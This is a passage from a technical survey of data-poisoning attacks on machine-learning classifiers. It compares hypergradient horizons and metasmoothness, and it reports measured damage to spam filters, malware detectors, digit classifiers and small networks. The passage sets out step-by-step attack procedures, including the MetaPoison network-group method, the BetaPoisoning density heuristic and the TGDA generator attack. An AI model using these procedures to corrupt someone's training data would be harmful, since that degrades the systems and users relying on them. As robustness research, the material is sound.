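Clarke and colleagues tested longer horizons most directly, though for training settings rather than poison. They tuned the learning rate, weight penalty and momentum of a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, starting from random values. Their short method differentiated exactly through the last five steps and updated the settings every ten steps during training. Their long method differentiated through either 200 steps or the whole run, and in the whole-run case it restarted training after each update. The first three datasets below are small regression problems, and Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing. The losses are averages on test data, so lower is better.

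| Dataset and length of training | Updates, short / long | Loss, five-step horizon | Loss, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Energy, 200 steps | 20 / 30 | 30 | 14 (all steps) |
| Kin8nm, 200 steps | 20 / 30 | 0.052 | 0.032 (all steps) |
| UCI Power, 200 steps | 20 / 30 | 100 | 49 (all steps) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 steps | 100 / 50 | 0.45 | 0.45 (all steps) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 steps | 1,000 / 50 | 0.386 | 0.400 (200 steps) |
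| UCI Energy, 4,000 steps | 400 / 30 | 0.93 | 5.2 (all steps) |

The full horizon roughly halved the loss on two of the three small problems and cut it by more than a third on the other, but made no difference on Fashion-MNIST. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the small datasets behave more like a quadratic, while on Fashion-MNIST the tuning gets stuck in local optima that are about equally good whatever the horizon. On UCI Energy with 4,000 steps, the full horizon did much worse despite using 30 times as much computation, which they attribute to it making only 30 updates instead of 400.

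The long horizon did better than the short one when it made more updates, and the same or worse when it made fewer. Because gradient accuracy and the number of updates changed together, the experiments cannot separate their effects. They do show that a more accurate gradient isn't always worth making fewer updates.

Clarke and colleagues also checked their approximation, which saves computation by evaluating every term at the current weights, against exact gradients. For the weight penalty, it tended to be more accurate with a shorter look-back, because older weights differ more from the current ones. For the learning rate, there was no clear trend.

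An attacker faces the same trade-off between accurate gradients and many updates. With 60,000 training steps, she can make 1,000 updates at a horizon of 60, or 12 at a horizon of 5,000. Someone tuning a learning rate can benefit from a value that suits only the current stage of training, because they can change it later. The attacker has to submit her poison before training begins, so it has to work at every stage.

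### The horizons that poisoning papers used

Most published indiscriminate attacks that unroll training use a shortened run or the victim's whole run. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a look-ahead, but it is a targeted attack, meant to make a network misclassify one chosen image.

| Attack | Model | Horizon in training steps | Victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muñoz-González and colleagues | Logistic regression, digits | 60 | Not reported |
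| | Adaline, spam and malware | 80 | Not reported |
| | Logistic regression, spam and malware | 100 | Not reported |
| | Network with ten hidden units, spam and malware | 200 | Not reported |
| | Convolutional network, digits | Not reported | Not reported |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | Logistic regression on digits, clothing and photographs | 140, 160, 500 | Same as the horizon |
| | Networks with two hidden layers, same datasets | 700, 800, 800 | Same as the horizon |
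| *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* | Small image classifier | The whole run of 12 passes through the data | Same as the horizon |
| *MetaPoison* (targeted) | Convolutional networks | Two, from many stages of training | Full training |

Muñoz-González and colleagues write that a truncated run with few iterations can estimate the outer gradient accurately, but they don't compare horizons to support this. They cite Domke for the idea, although his results were worse with only a few steps.

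Carnerero-Cano and colleagues avoid the gap between attacker and victim by training the model on which they test the poison for as many steps as they unrolled, with the same step size and the full dataset at each step. Their logistic regression always starts from zero weights, so the attacker differentiates through the same run that the victim will carry out. Their neural networks start from random weights, so the victim's run differs from the attacker's but has the same length. They therefore measure the poison's effect on victims who stop after 140 to 800 steps. Longer training might increase the damage from poison that acts through flat directions, or reduce the damage from poison that only slows learning.

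As in the 2017 experiments, memory was no obstacle, since storing the digit network's 25,393 weights for all 700 steps takes 71 megabytes. Computation time was the larger burden. Each batch of 350 poison points took 180 updates, or 126,000 training steps without the backward passes, and reaching 35% poison took five batches. With a horizon of 60, the same number of updates would have needed less than a tenth of the computation.

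They write that too small a $T$ may give a poor hypergradient, while a larger $T$ brings it closer to the exact one but risks overfitting the outer objective. Overfitting here means that the poisoning points raise the loss on the attacker's validation data more than on the victim's test data. They take this warning from earlier work on hyperparameters and report no experiment that varies only $T$.

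No published study appears to have measured short-horizon bias for indiscriminate poisoning. The worked examples above show that the bias can be large, and the hyperparameter experiments show that it sometimes makes little difference. Neither shows how much more damage the 60-step and 200-step attacks of 2017 would have done with longer horizons. If the victims trained for longer than the attackers unrolled, the 2017 results may understate how vulnerable the models were.

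### Many networks at different stages

MetaPoison keeps the horizon very short and tries to make up for it by covering the whole of training. The difficulty that it addresses comes from reusing one network. If the attacker updates the poison while a single network trains, the poison keeps adapting to that network's current weights. By the end it suits a nearly finished network, and it may no longer work on a new one. Huang and colleagues therefore use a group of networks:

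1. Start several networks from different random weights and train each for a different number of passes through the data, so that some are new and others nearly finished.
2. From each network, take two training steps on a batch that includes the poison, and compute the attacker's loss at the weights reached.
3. Average these losses over the networks, differentiate the average with respect to the poison, and update the poison.
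4. Train every network a little further. When one reaches the end of training, replace it with a new one that has fresh random weights. Then return to step 2.

Each update therefore reflects early, middle and late training. The fresh random weights also stop the poison from fitting one particular starting point. Memory use does not grow with the length of training, because the attacker differentiates through only two steps and can process the networks one after another.

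The remedy corrects for the stage of training but leaves the look-ahead at two steps. In the two-curvature example, two steps keep 19% of the true effect in the steep direction and 0.2% in the flat one. Averaging over networks at different stages does not restore the missing effect, because every network in the group has the same two-step limit.

This bias may matter less for a targeted attack, because the attacker only needs to change the prediction for a single image and can use whichever directions respond quickly. An indiscriminate attacker has to raise the loss on all inputs, while the clean points, usually a large majority, pull the weights back at every step. Damage in a steep direction appears quickly, but the clean data also undo it quickly if the poison's effect weakens later in training. Damage in a flat direction lasts but builds up slowly, so a two-step look-ahead captures little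 of it.

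## When exact gradients through long training are unusable

Unrolling the victim's whole training run avoids truncation bias, but the resulting gradient may still be unusable. Over thousands of steps, the exact hypergradient of a neural network can grow until it overflows the computer's number format. Even when it stays finite and correct, it can be a very poor predictor of the effect of any change to the poison large enough to matter.

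### How small growth compounds

The backward recursion multiplies the vector $a$ by one matrix per training step, so by the time it reaches the start of training

$$a_0=(I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{T-1})\,a_T.$$

Each factor is a step Jacobian, the derivative of the weights after one training step with respect to the weights before it. It multiplies the component of $a$ along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. This multiplier is larger than 1 if the loss curves downward, and below −1 if the loss curves upward so steeply that the training step overshoots the minimum along that direction and ends at a higher loss.

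Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the training loss has curvature 0.05 along one weight and −0.05 along another. Each backward step shrinks the first component of $a$ by 0.5% and enlarges the second by 0.5%. The validation gradient is 1 in both directions, and the poison has two features, each pushing equally hard on a different weight. The hypergradient then has these components:

| Horizon $T$ | Feature acting on curvature 0.05 | Feature acting on curvature −0.05 |
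|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 2,900 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 1.4 trillion |
| 20,000 | 20 | overflow in 32-bit arithmetic |

Discarding the hypergradient's length, as many attacks do, does not solve the problem. A pixel usually affects both growing and non-growing directions, and at long horizons the growing directions determine the sign of that pixel's component of the hypergradient.

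Growth rates like this occur in practice. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used exact hypergradients to predict how a model's loss would change if some training examples were missing. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a language model with 86 million weights, trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The vector $a$ grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backward through the run. After 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores for blocks of training text were infinite or undefined. A number that starts at 1 and grows by 0.5% per step exceeds the 32-bit floating-point limit after about 17,800 steps. This would spoil the contributions from the first 42% of training, which is close to the measured 44.7%.

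Lee and colleagues then repeated the calculation with a limit on the size of $a$. All the scores were finite, so they tested them by removing sets of blocks, retraining, and comparing the predicted changes in loss with the real ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. With only 12 retrained models for each seed, neither differs reliably from chance. Limiting the size of $a$ rescales it without changing its direction, so it cannot remove a direction that already dominates.

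Short training windows worked much better. In a larger model with 152 million weights, the median correlation was at least 0.86 for each of four 100-step windows. In the smaller model, some windows reached 0.99, but the correlation fell to −0.08 when the window grew to 400 steps. The longer windows also used smaller batches, so the experiment does not show which change caused the drop.

### Correct slopes, wrong forecasts

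A real loss cannot curve downward forever, so the weights eventually reach a region with different curvature. The hypergradient is then a steep slope that holds only over a very short distance.

The earlier two-valley example shows this. The training gradient is $w^3-w-0.1x$ and the validation loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. Suppose training starts at $w=0$, on the ridge between the valleys, with a step size of 0.1 and the poison at $x=0$. The weight never moves, because the training gradient there is zero. The curvature is −1, so the Jacobian of each step is 1.1, and after 100 steps the hypergradient is −1,378.

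An attacker who lowers $x$ by 0.01 would therefore expect the validation loss to rise by 13.8. It rises by only 1.5, because the weight slides into the left-hand valley and stops near −1. Lowering $x$ by 1 should raise the loss by 1,378 but raises it by only 1.6. The hypergradient is accurate only for changes of about 0.0001 or less. At $x=-1$ it is only −0.09, so the loss changes steeply over a narrow range of poison values and is nearly flat beside it.

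### Chaotic training

Maclaurin and colleagues ran into this problem with only 50 training steps. They trained a network with two hidden layers at many learning rates and plotted the final loss and its hypergradient. At high rates, the hypergradient no longer indicated how a moderate change in the rate would affect the loss. They connected this to Barak Pearlmutter's 1996 thesis, which showed that large learning rates make training chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow into large ones. As a partial remedy, they started with small learning rates and stopped tuning when the hypergradient began to grow. A poisoner can also stop early but does not set the victim's learning rate.

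Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, studied small neural networks that are trained to update the weights of other networks. To show how sensitive ordinary training can be, they trained a two-layer network for 40 steps at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with every random choice fixed. The runs were similar at first, but the trained models differed drastically even though the rates differed by only 1%. Longer training made the final loss a less smooth function of the training settings, with near-jumps in a small example.

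They responded by smoothing the outer loss, averaging it over small random changes to the settings. They could estimate the gradient of that average either by averaging exact hypergradients or with a black-box method that uses only the loss values at the changed settings. Early in tuning, the variance of the exact hypergradients was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of the black-box estimates, but later it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy.

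Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, traced the difference to the step Jacobians. They illustrated it with a shallow bowl covered in fine ripples. The ripples are only 0.1 high, but their slope grows with their frequency and reaches 32 at a frequency setting of 1,000, while the bowl's slope halfway up the plotted range is 0.1. Exact gradients therefore mostly reflect the ripples, and the number of samples needed to average them can grow exponentially with the horizon. Black-box estimates stay well behaved but get worse as the number of adjustable values rises, so they suit an optimizer with about a thousand parameters much better than a poisoning attack on three million pixel values.

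In these experiments, the loss was smooth along many random directions through the learned optimizer's parameters. The paper shows the one direction out of ten that displayed the instability most clearly.

### Metasmoothness

The remaining option is to change the training procedure until its gradients become useful. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* reports that hypergradients through standard training were often infinite and generally unhelpful, and introduces metasmoothness to measure the problem. Let $f(x)$ be the validation loss after training on poison $x$, let $v$ be a direction in which to change the poison, and let $h$ be a small step. The slope of $f$ over that step, and the metasmoothness, are

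$$\Delta(x)=\frac{f(x+hv)-f(x)}{h},\qquad S=\left|\frac{\Delta(x+hv)-\Delta(x)}{h}\right|.$$

A small $S$ means the slope hardly changes from one step to the next. If the whole gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, a gradient step of size $1/\beta$ is guaranteed to make progress. The definition of $S$ uses only trained models, so an error in the hypergradient code cannot affect it.

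The value of $S$ is hard to interpret, and it depends on the validation loss chosen. In the two-valley example, moving down from $x=0$ gives about 15,000 at $h=0.01$ and 1.5 at $h=1$. The paper therefore uses a second version, called empirical metasmoothness, which compares the trained weights:

1. Train three models with the same random choices, on $x$, $x+hv$ and $x+2hv$.
2. For each weight, check whether it moved in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third. Score 1 if it did and −1 if it did not.
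3. Average the scores, weighting each by the distance between that weight's values in the first and third models.

Suppose three weights start at 0, move to 2, 3 and −1, and then move to 6, 1 and −3. The first and third keep their direction and the second reverses, so the weighted score is (6 − 1 + 3)/10 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that every weight kept its direction. If training were so chaotic that the three runs ended at unrelated weights, the score would average 0.

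The test doesn't account for how far each weight moves in each half, so a weight that moves by 1 and then by 100 still counts as smooth. It also checks only one random direction from the unaltered data, while an attack follows the hypergradient and may move much further from that data. The paper uses the score despite these limits because it proved useful.

### Smoother recipes and their cost

The paper applied the test to many ways of training ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It changed the data by adding random noise to 1,000 training images. Standard training recipes were not metasmooth. Placing batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's signals across a batch, before the activation function instead of after it was crucial to metasmoothness, as was scaling down the network's final output. Greater width also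 helped, and batch size mattered.

Smaller outputs probably help because dividing them by 10 divides the curvature of the loss in the last layer's weights by about 100 at the same predicted probabilities. That keeps the step Jacobians closer to 1. The recipe for the poisoning experiment also used average pooling, as mentioned earlier. (The text gives the output scaling as a factor of 10 and the table of settings as 8.)

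These changes reduce accuracy only slightly. The most metasmooth recipes came close to the best accuracy, though the most accurate recipes were not always metasmooth. In the poisoning experiment, the smooth recipe reached 92.4% accuracy on clean data, compared with 92.8% for a standard recipe.

Adam needs a further change because it divides by the square root of a running average. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, but adding 0.0000001 under the root limits it to about 1,600. For fine-tuning a language model, this constant and the learning rate were chosen together using the metasmoothness score. A much larger constant made training less smooth, as did a much higher or lower learning rate.

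Smoothing a long training run can reduce accuracy far more. Lee and colleagues' 86-million-weight model solved 189 of 200 held-out arithmetic problems when trained with its usual optimizer, but none when trained with stronger damping.

### Does the score predict a successful attack?

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* tested whether metasmoothness matters for optimization by running gradient ascent on the validation loss for ResNet-9 recipes with different metasmoothness scores. The ascent changed the loss more for smoother recipes. This evidence covers one architecture and one dataset, and it does not show whether smoother recipes give better gradients or are simply easier to poison.

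Data removal provides a separate check, because the predictions can be compared with the results of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random 1% subsets of the training data and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual losses for a smooth ResNet-9, against 0.25 for the best earlier method. For fine-tuning a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97. These results suggest that smooth training gives informative gradients, at least for small changes. Removing 1% of the data at random is a much milder change than redrawing 1,000 images to do as much damage as possible.

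### Victims with other recipes

An attacker cannot make the victim move a normalization layer or scale down an output. She can compute useful gradients on her own smooth copy of the model, but the victim will probably train a standard one. Useful gradients on the copy therefore do not show that the attack would work on the victim's model.

A transfer experiment can answer this objection. The attacker makes the poison on the smooth copy, without using the standard recipe at any point, then trains a standard model from new random weights, once with the poison and once on clean data, and compares their test accuracy. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* reports this experiment for one standard recipe, and most of the damage carried over.

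The random seed also matters. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of text by their influence in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were nearly uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). A block's influence can thus be specific to one run, even where the hypergradient predicts that run well. Poison fitted to a single run may fail on the next, so a transfer test has to train the victim in a new run.

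Running the attack directly on a standard training recipe is a poor test of robustness. If the hypergradients are infinite or chaotic, the attack will do little damage whether or not the model is robust.

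## Measured effects on linear classifiers and small neural networks

Linear classifiers and very small networks avoid most of the problems of long, chaotic training, and nearly all the back-gradient experiments of 2017 used them. Muñoz-González and colleagues considerably degraded spam filters, malware detectors and digit classifiers, but their attack had almost no effect on the one deep network they tested.

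### Spam and malware

The spam dataset, Spambase, contains 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. Each email has 54 binary features, which record whether particular words occur in it. The malware dataset contains 530 samples of ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) and 549 harmless programs. Each program has 400 binary features, which record actions such as calls to the operating system and changes to files.

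Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked Adaline, logistic regression and the network with ten hidden units on both datasets. They averaged the results over ten random splits. In each split, the victim trained on 100 examples, the attacker measured validation loss on 400 others, and the rest served as test data. The attacker had perfect knowledge and added up to 20 poison points.

On Spambase, the test error of both linear classifiers rose to as much as 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data (15 to 18 poisoning points, depending on how one counts the share). The neural network's error rose to as much as 25%. Results on the ransomware data were similar, except that the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

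Two details make these numbers harder to interpret. The poison points began as label-flipped copies of training examples, and a wrong label does some damage by itself. Muñoz-González and colleagues report a comparison with random label flips only for digits, so the spam and malware results do not show how much damage the hypergradient added. The features are also binary (a word is either in an email or not), but gradient ascent can move them to any value between 0 and 1. The paper does not describe any rounding, so a spammer might not be able to send the points that did the damage.

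### Transfer between small models

The same experiments tested attackers who used a surrogate learner, making the poison against one of the three learners when the victim trained a different one.

Poison made against either linear classifier damaged the other about as much as its own target. It did less damage to the ten-unit network, though still a noticeable amount. Poison made against the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. This is likely because both linear classifiers separate the classes with a flat boundary, so a point that tilts one boundary also tilts the other. A network can bend its boundary, and poison that exploits the bends has little effect on a flat one.

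Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, tested more models on telling 8s from 9s. They used 500 training digits and up to 125 poison points, which is 20% of the final training set. They used implicit differentiation to make the poison against support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with strong and weak regularization. They then trained these models, random forests, a network with two hidden layers and a convolutional network on the poisoned data.

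The best surrogates mostly matched the victim's complexity. The random forests were quite robust, and so were the neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularized linear models. In some cases, poison made against a surrogate did more damage than poison made directly against the victim. The direct attack therefore did not find the worst possible poison in those cases, so the perfect-knowledge results are lower bounds on the worst-case damage in practice as well as in theory.

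### Handwritten digits

Earlier poisoning attacks targeted two-class problems. Muñoz-González and colleagues extended theirs to a logistic regression classifier that distinguished all ten digits. They first tested the method on an artificial dataset with three classes and two features, where they could plot the validation loss for every position of a single poison point. The loss closely followed the error rate, which matters because the attacker optimizes the loss in order to raise the error rate.

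The error-generic experiment on digits used ten random splits, each with 1,000 training images, 1,000 validation images and 8,000 test images. The attack added as many as 60 poison points, each starting as a copy of a random training image with a random wrong label. With less than 6% poison, it almost doubled the classifier's error. Errors rose by similar amounts for all ten digits, although 5s were more vulnerable than most.

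The baseline was a set of validation images given random wrong labels and added to the training set unchanged. These did much less damage than the optimized points. The baseline is weak because the images were chosen at random, without regard to which would do the most harm, but it shows that changing the pixels contributed much more than wrong labels alone.

The error-specific attack targeted 8s, aiming to have them classified as 3s. The attacker's validation data contained only 8s, all labelled 3, and she added up to 40 poison points that began as 3s and 8s with their labels swapped. The victim again trained on 1,000 digits. With less than 4% poison, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s became 3s. The error on 3s rose slightly. The attacker's objective did not reward correct answers on the other digits, so the clean training data must have preserved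 the model's accuracy on them.

The 4% figure understates the attacker's strength. About 200 of the 1,000 clean digits were 3s or 8s, and all the poison had one of those two labels, so it made up about a sixth of the examples that determine the boundary between them. The damage is smaller when measured over all inputs, because 8s are about a tenth of the test digits and a rise of 30 percentage points in their error rate adds only about 3 points to the overall error.

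### The convolutional network

The last experiment in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms* tested the attack on a deep learning model, the convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. The attacker added 10 poison points, just under 1% of the training set, and optimized them one at a time in two passes. To save computation, the attacker used a line search to find a good step length along each hypergradient, since a fixed step would need more rounds of training. Muñoz-González and colleagues repeated the experiment on five data splits and ran the same attack on logistic regression for comparison.

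| Model | Clean error | With 10 optimized points | With 10 random label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Convolutional network | Not reported | Slight rise, not significant | No substantial effect |

Poison made against logistic regression had no effect on the network. Poison made against the network had about the same effect on logistic regression as random label flips. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that the network's accuracy fell by less than 1% and describes the attack as ineffective.

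Muñoz-González and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept and name the lack of a thorough test on deep networks as their main limitation. They also conclude that an attacker who controls a small fraction of the training data can significantly compromise neural networks. Their evidence comes from the network with ten hidden units and about 15% poison.

### Why the network resisted

The small poisoning budget, ten points in 1,000, may partly explain the attack's weak effect on the convolutional network. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the same ten points more than doubled the error of logistic regression. The small network faced budgets of up to 20 points per 100, so network size and budget changed together, and no experiment in the paper separates their effects.

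Optimizing the poisoning points one at a time may have weakened the attack more against the network than against logistic regression. A network with 450,000 weights may be able to learn one mislabelled image as an exception without changing its predictions elsewhere. In that case, the hypergradient for that image is close to zero wherever the attacker moves it, even if moving ten images together could cause substantial damage. Logistic regression cannot easily learn such exceptions, so each point has an effect that the attacker can increase by gradient ascent.

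The hypergradient may also have been inaccurate, either because the printed algorithm reverses training only approximately or because of truncation bias. The paper gives neither the horizon for this network nor the length of the victim's training.

The finished poison images made against logistic regression were visibly different from the digits they started as, while those made against the network were indistinguishable from theirs. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that this might reflect the shape of the network's decision function, as with adversarial examples, where tiny changes to a test image fool a deep network. Tiny changes to training images can also be effective: Demontis and colleagues found that digits that had hardly changed did great damage to weakly regularized support vector machines. But the network's poison did no significant damage, and a search that stalled near its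 starting point would produce the same result.

Finally, the network may really be more robust. Demontis and colleagues suggest that high-capacity models can fit outlying points without misclassifying the others, which would explain why their neural networks withstood poison crafted against simple linear models. However, they tested the networks only with this transferred poison, because they considered designing an efficient direct attack an open problem.

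Being able to fit every training point is not enough to protect a model from poisoning. On the ransomware data, the attack damaged a linear classifier with about 400 weights and at most 120 training points, even though the classifier could in principle fit most or all of the poison and clean data together. A model would be protected if it could fit a poison point without changing its predictions on other inputs, but nobody measured that ability directly.

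Earlier attacks on neural networks seem at least as likely to have failed because the search missed effective poison as because the networks are robust. Lu and colleagues attribute the failure to how those attacks posed the problem or to how much computation they needed. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) proposes generating poison with a trained network because the earlier approach was hard to apply to deep networks and large training sets. The metagradient attack of 2025, which used many more poison points and exact hypergradients, did damage a deeper network.

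### Whether linear classifiers need a bilevel attack

For linear classifiers the opposite doubt arises, because a much simpler attack might do as well. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, call bilevel optimization the hammer and the linear classifier the nut. Their attack, BetaPoisoning, ignores training altogether and places mislabelled points where one class is densest:

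1. Choose a class to attack, and another class whose label the poison will carry.
2. Draw $k$ random clean examples of the attacked class, $x_1,\dots,x_k$, and form the poison point as a weighted sum, $x_p=\sum_i\beta_i x_i$.
3. Adjust the weights $\beta$ by gradient ascent to raise the estimated density of the attacked class at $x_p$. Clip $x_p$ to the feasible set, and stop when the density hardly changes.

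The density estimate is an average over the attacker's $n$ clean examples of that class,

$$P(x_p)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_p-x_j\|^2}{h}\right),$$

where $h$ is the average distance between pairs of examples. The point ends up looking like a typical member of one class with the label of another. With enough such points, no flat boundary can classify both the poison and the clean examples correctly.

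The attacker needs only some data similar to the victim's and never trains a model. The weighted sum also leaves fewer numbers to optimize. For digits, 15 coefficients were enough instead of 784 pixels, and for small colour photographs, 30 were enough instead of 3,072 pixel values.

Cinà and colleagues did not expect the heuristic to work, because the bilevel objective favors poison in a different place. In their two-dimensional illustration, the validation loss is highest when the poison lies in a far corner of the feasible set, well away from the densest region. Yet the heuristic did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and sometimes more when the victim used weak regularization.

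The tests used support vector machines and logistic regression on two pairs of digits (400 training images) and two pairs of photograph classes (300 training images), with five repetitions of each test. The running times below are for 100 poison digits or 75 poison photographs, which make up a fifth of the training set once added.

| Task | Victim | Gradient attack | Density heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
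| Digits | Support vector machine | 123–168 s | About 11 s |
| Digits | Logistic regression | 261–460 s | About 11 s |
| Photographs | Support vector machine | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
| Photographs | Logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

In the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, the slowest gradient attack took almost five hours, over 2,000 times as long as the heuristic. But the table does not include the back-gradient attack. The gradient attacks it lists are Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines and Demontis and colleagues' attack on logistic regression, which both use implicit differentiation.

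Demontis and colleagues' formula for logistic regression contains the inverse of the full Hessian, which takes time of order $p^3$ to compute for $p$ features. Photographs have 3.9 times as many features as digits, so computing the inverse should take about 60 times as long. The measured times were 62 to 65 times as long with strong regularization and 14 to 15 times as long with weak regularization. The inverse may therefore account for much of the difference in time, and an attacker can avoid computing it by using conjugate gradients or unrolling.

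A later result suggests that solving the bilevel problem need not be slow for linear models. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, replaced the victim's training with its stationarity condition, then used a standard solver on the resulting one-level problem to find the poison features and the victim's weights jointly. They ran the solver from five random starting points and kept the best result. This took less than a second on average for seven of eight datasets, and between 8 and 68 seconds for Spambase, depending on the budget. Like gradient ascent, the solver found only local optima.

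If the heuristic, which ignores training, does as much damage as poison optimized through training, gradient ascent probably stopped well short of the worst case. An attack can also raise the loss without raising the error rate much. When Costa and colleagues increased the poison on Spambase from 5% to 20%, the loss on clean training data rose from about 908 to 998, but accuracy hardly changed. Anyone using bilevel attacks to measure the robustness of a linear model should therefore also run the heuristic and report the larger damage.

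Cinà and colleagues leave nonlinear classifiers to future work. For three-class problems, they compare the heuristic only with random label flips, because the rival attacks handle only two classes. They test only on images, where a blend of several examples still has valid pixel values, whereas a blend of binary feature lists, as in the spam and ransomware data, generally isn't binary. The heuristic has remained in use, and *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) studies defences against it.

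### What 100 to 1,000 training points can show

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, criticize earlier tests on convex models, including those by Demontis and colleagues, for using very small datasets and not comparing competing attacks. They do not mention the 2017 back-gradient paper, but it used training sets of the same size and compared its attack only with random label flips.

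Four leading attacks on linear models, run with 3% poison and no defences, mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. For a linear support vector machine, the error rose by less than 4 points on two pairs of digits (1 against 7 and 6 against 9), by about 9 points on images of dogs and fish, and by over 30 points on the Enron spam data, from 2.9% to 34.8%. An analysis of these results traces much of the variation to how far apart the classes lie, how much each class varies, and how far poison points can move within the feasible set.

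Costa and colleagues found a similar spread with logistic regression. The table gives the average drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, over five splits.

| Dataset | Training examples | Loss at 5% poison | Loss at 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-market direction | 375 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Breast-cancer diagnosis | 205 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Glass identification | 64 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Radar signals | 105 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
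| Orange-juice brand choice | 321 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Counterfeit banknotes | 412 | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Private or public college | 233 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Spambase | 1,380 | 26.0 | 26.7 |

The stock-market classifier was only 51% accurate before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose. The model with the largest training set was damaged most at 5% poisoning, so a small training set alone does not make a model easy to poison. The comparison between training-set sizes is confounded, because the same weight penalty constrains a model more when it has fewer examples.

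These results support the 2017 finding that spam filters are easy to poison, and suggest that the 2017 attack was far from the worst case. With 5% poison, Costa and colleagues reduced a Spambase classifier to little better than chance, while the 2017 attack needed 15% to raise the error to 30%. The two experiments used different features, training-set sizes and penalties, so the gap is only suggestive.

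Suya and colleagues prove that the damage done by the best possible attack on a finite training set approaches a fixed value as the set grows, which also gives some reason to take small experiments seriously. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, an error rate that changes smoothly with the weights, and enough data for the training loss to represent the loss on the whole population. A hundred examples may come reasonably close to meeting the last condition with 54 features, but they do not with 400, so the damage measured in the ransomware experiment may be much larger or smaller than what a detector trained on thousands of programs would suffer.

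Comparisons made on the same small dataset are more reliable than the absolute numbers. In the digit experiments, optimized points do more damage than random label flips when the training data, budget and learner are the same. The transfer results between the two linear classifiers are also comparisons of this kind, but nobody has checked whether the pattern holds on full-size datasets.

Repeating the 2017 experiments on full datasets would have required far more computation. The standard digit dataset has 60,000 training images, 60 times as many as the victim models were trained on, so poisoning the same share of the data requires 60 times as many points. Each full-batch training step also takes 60 times as long. An attacker who optimizes one point at a time, with the same horizon and number of updates per point, would therefore need about 3,600 times the computation.

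## Measured effects on deep networks

Muñoz-González and colleagues ran their back-gradient attack on about 1,000 training images at a time. In 2022, Lu and colleagues ran the same code on the full handwritten-digit dataset. The attack took about 90 days of computation and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

When classifiers were trained to tell 1s from 7s with the poison held at 3%, both the back-gradient attack and the older attack on support vector machines did less damage as the training set grew. Experiments on small training sets can therefore overstate how fragile a learning algorithm is in ordinary use.

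### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues proposed a faster attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which alternates between updating the poison and the model. The "total" gradient is the hypergradient, which TGDA computes with the implicit formula at the model's current weights.

The attacker also optimizes the weights of a second network, the generator, instead of the poison pixels. The generator takes a training image with its label and outputs an altered image, and the chain rule carries the gradient from the pixels back to the generator's weights. The generator has the same number of weights however many images it alters, so the running time does not grow with the poisoning budget.

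1. Train the victim's model on clean data, and train the generator to reproduce its input images.
2. Pass part of the training set through the generator. The altered images, with their original labels, are the poison.
3. Update the generator by one step along the total gradient, then train the model for 20 steps on the clean data and the new poison. Repeat for 200 passes through the data.
4. Discard the model. Train a new one from scratch on the clean data plus the finished poison, and measure its accuracy on test data.

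Both TGDA and the back-gradient attack use second derivatives of the training loss. They differ in how far ahead the gradient looks. Lu and colleagues describe the back-gradient attack as unrolling $k$ training steps, and TGDA as the limit when $k$ goes to infinity. That is right only along directions in which the training loss curves upward. Adding the inverse Hessian to the earlier example, which had a step size of 0.1, gives these multipliers of the validation gradient:

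| Curvature of the training loss | 60 unrolled steps | 1,000 unrolled steps | Inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.2 | 19.9 | 20 |
| −0.05 | 7.0 | 2,900 | −20 |

In directions where the loss curves downward, the inverse Hessian is negative, so a TGDA attacker would push the poison the wrong way along them, at least if the victim keeps training.

### Damage and running time on digits

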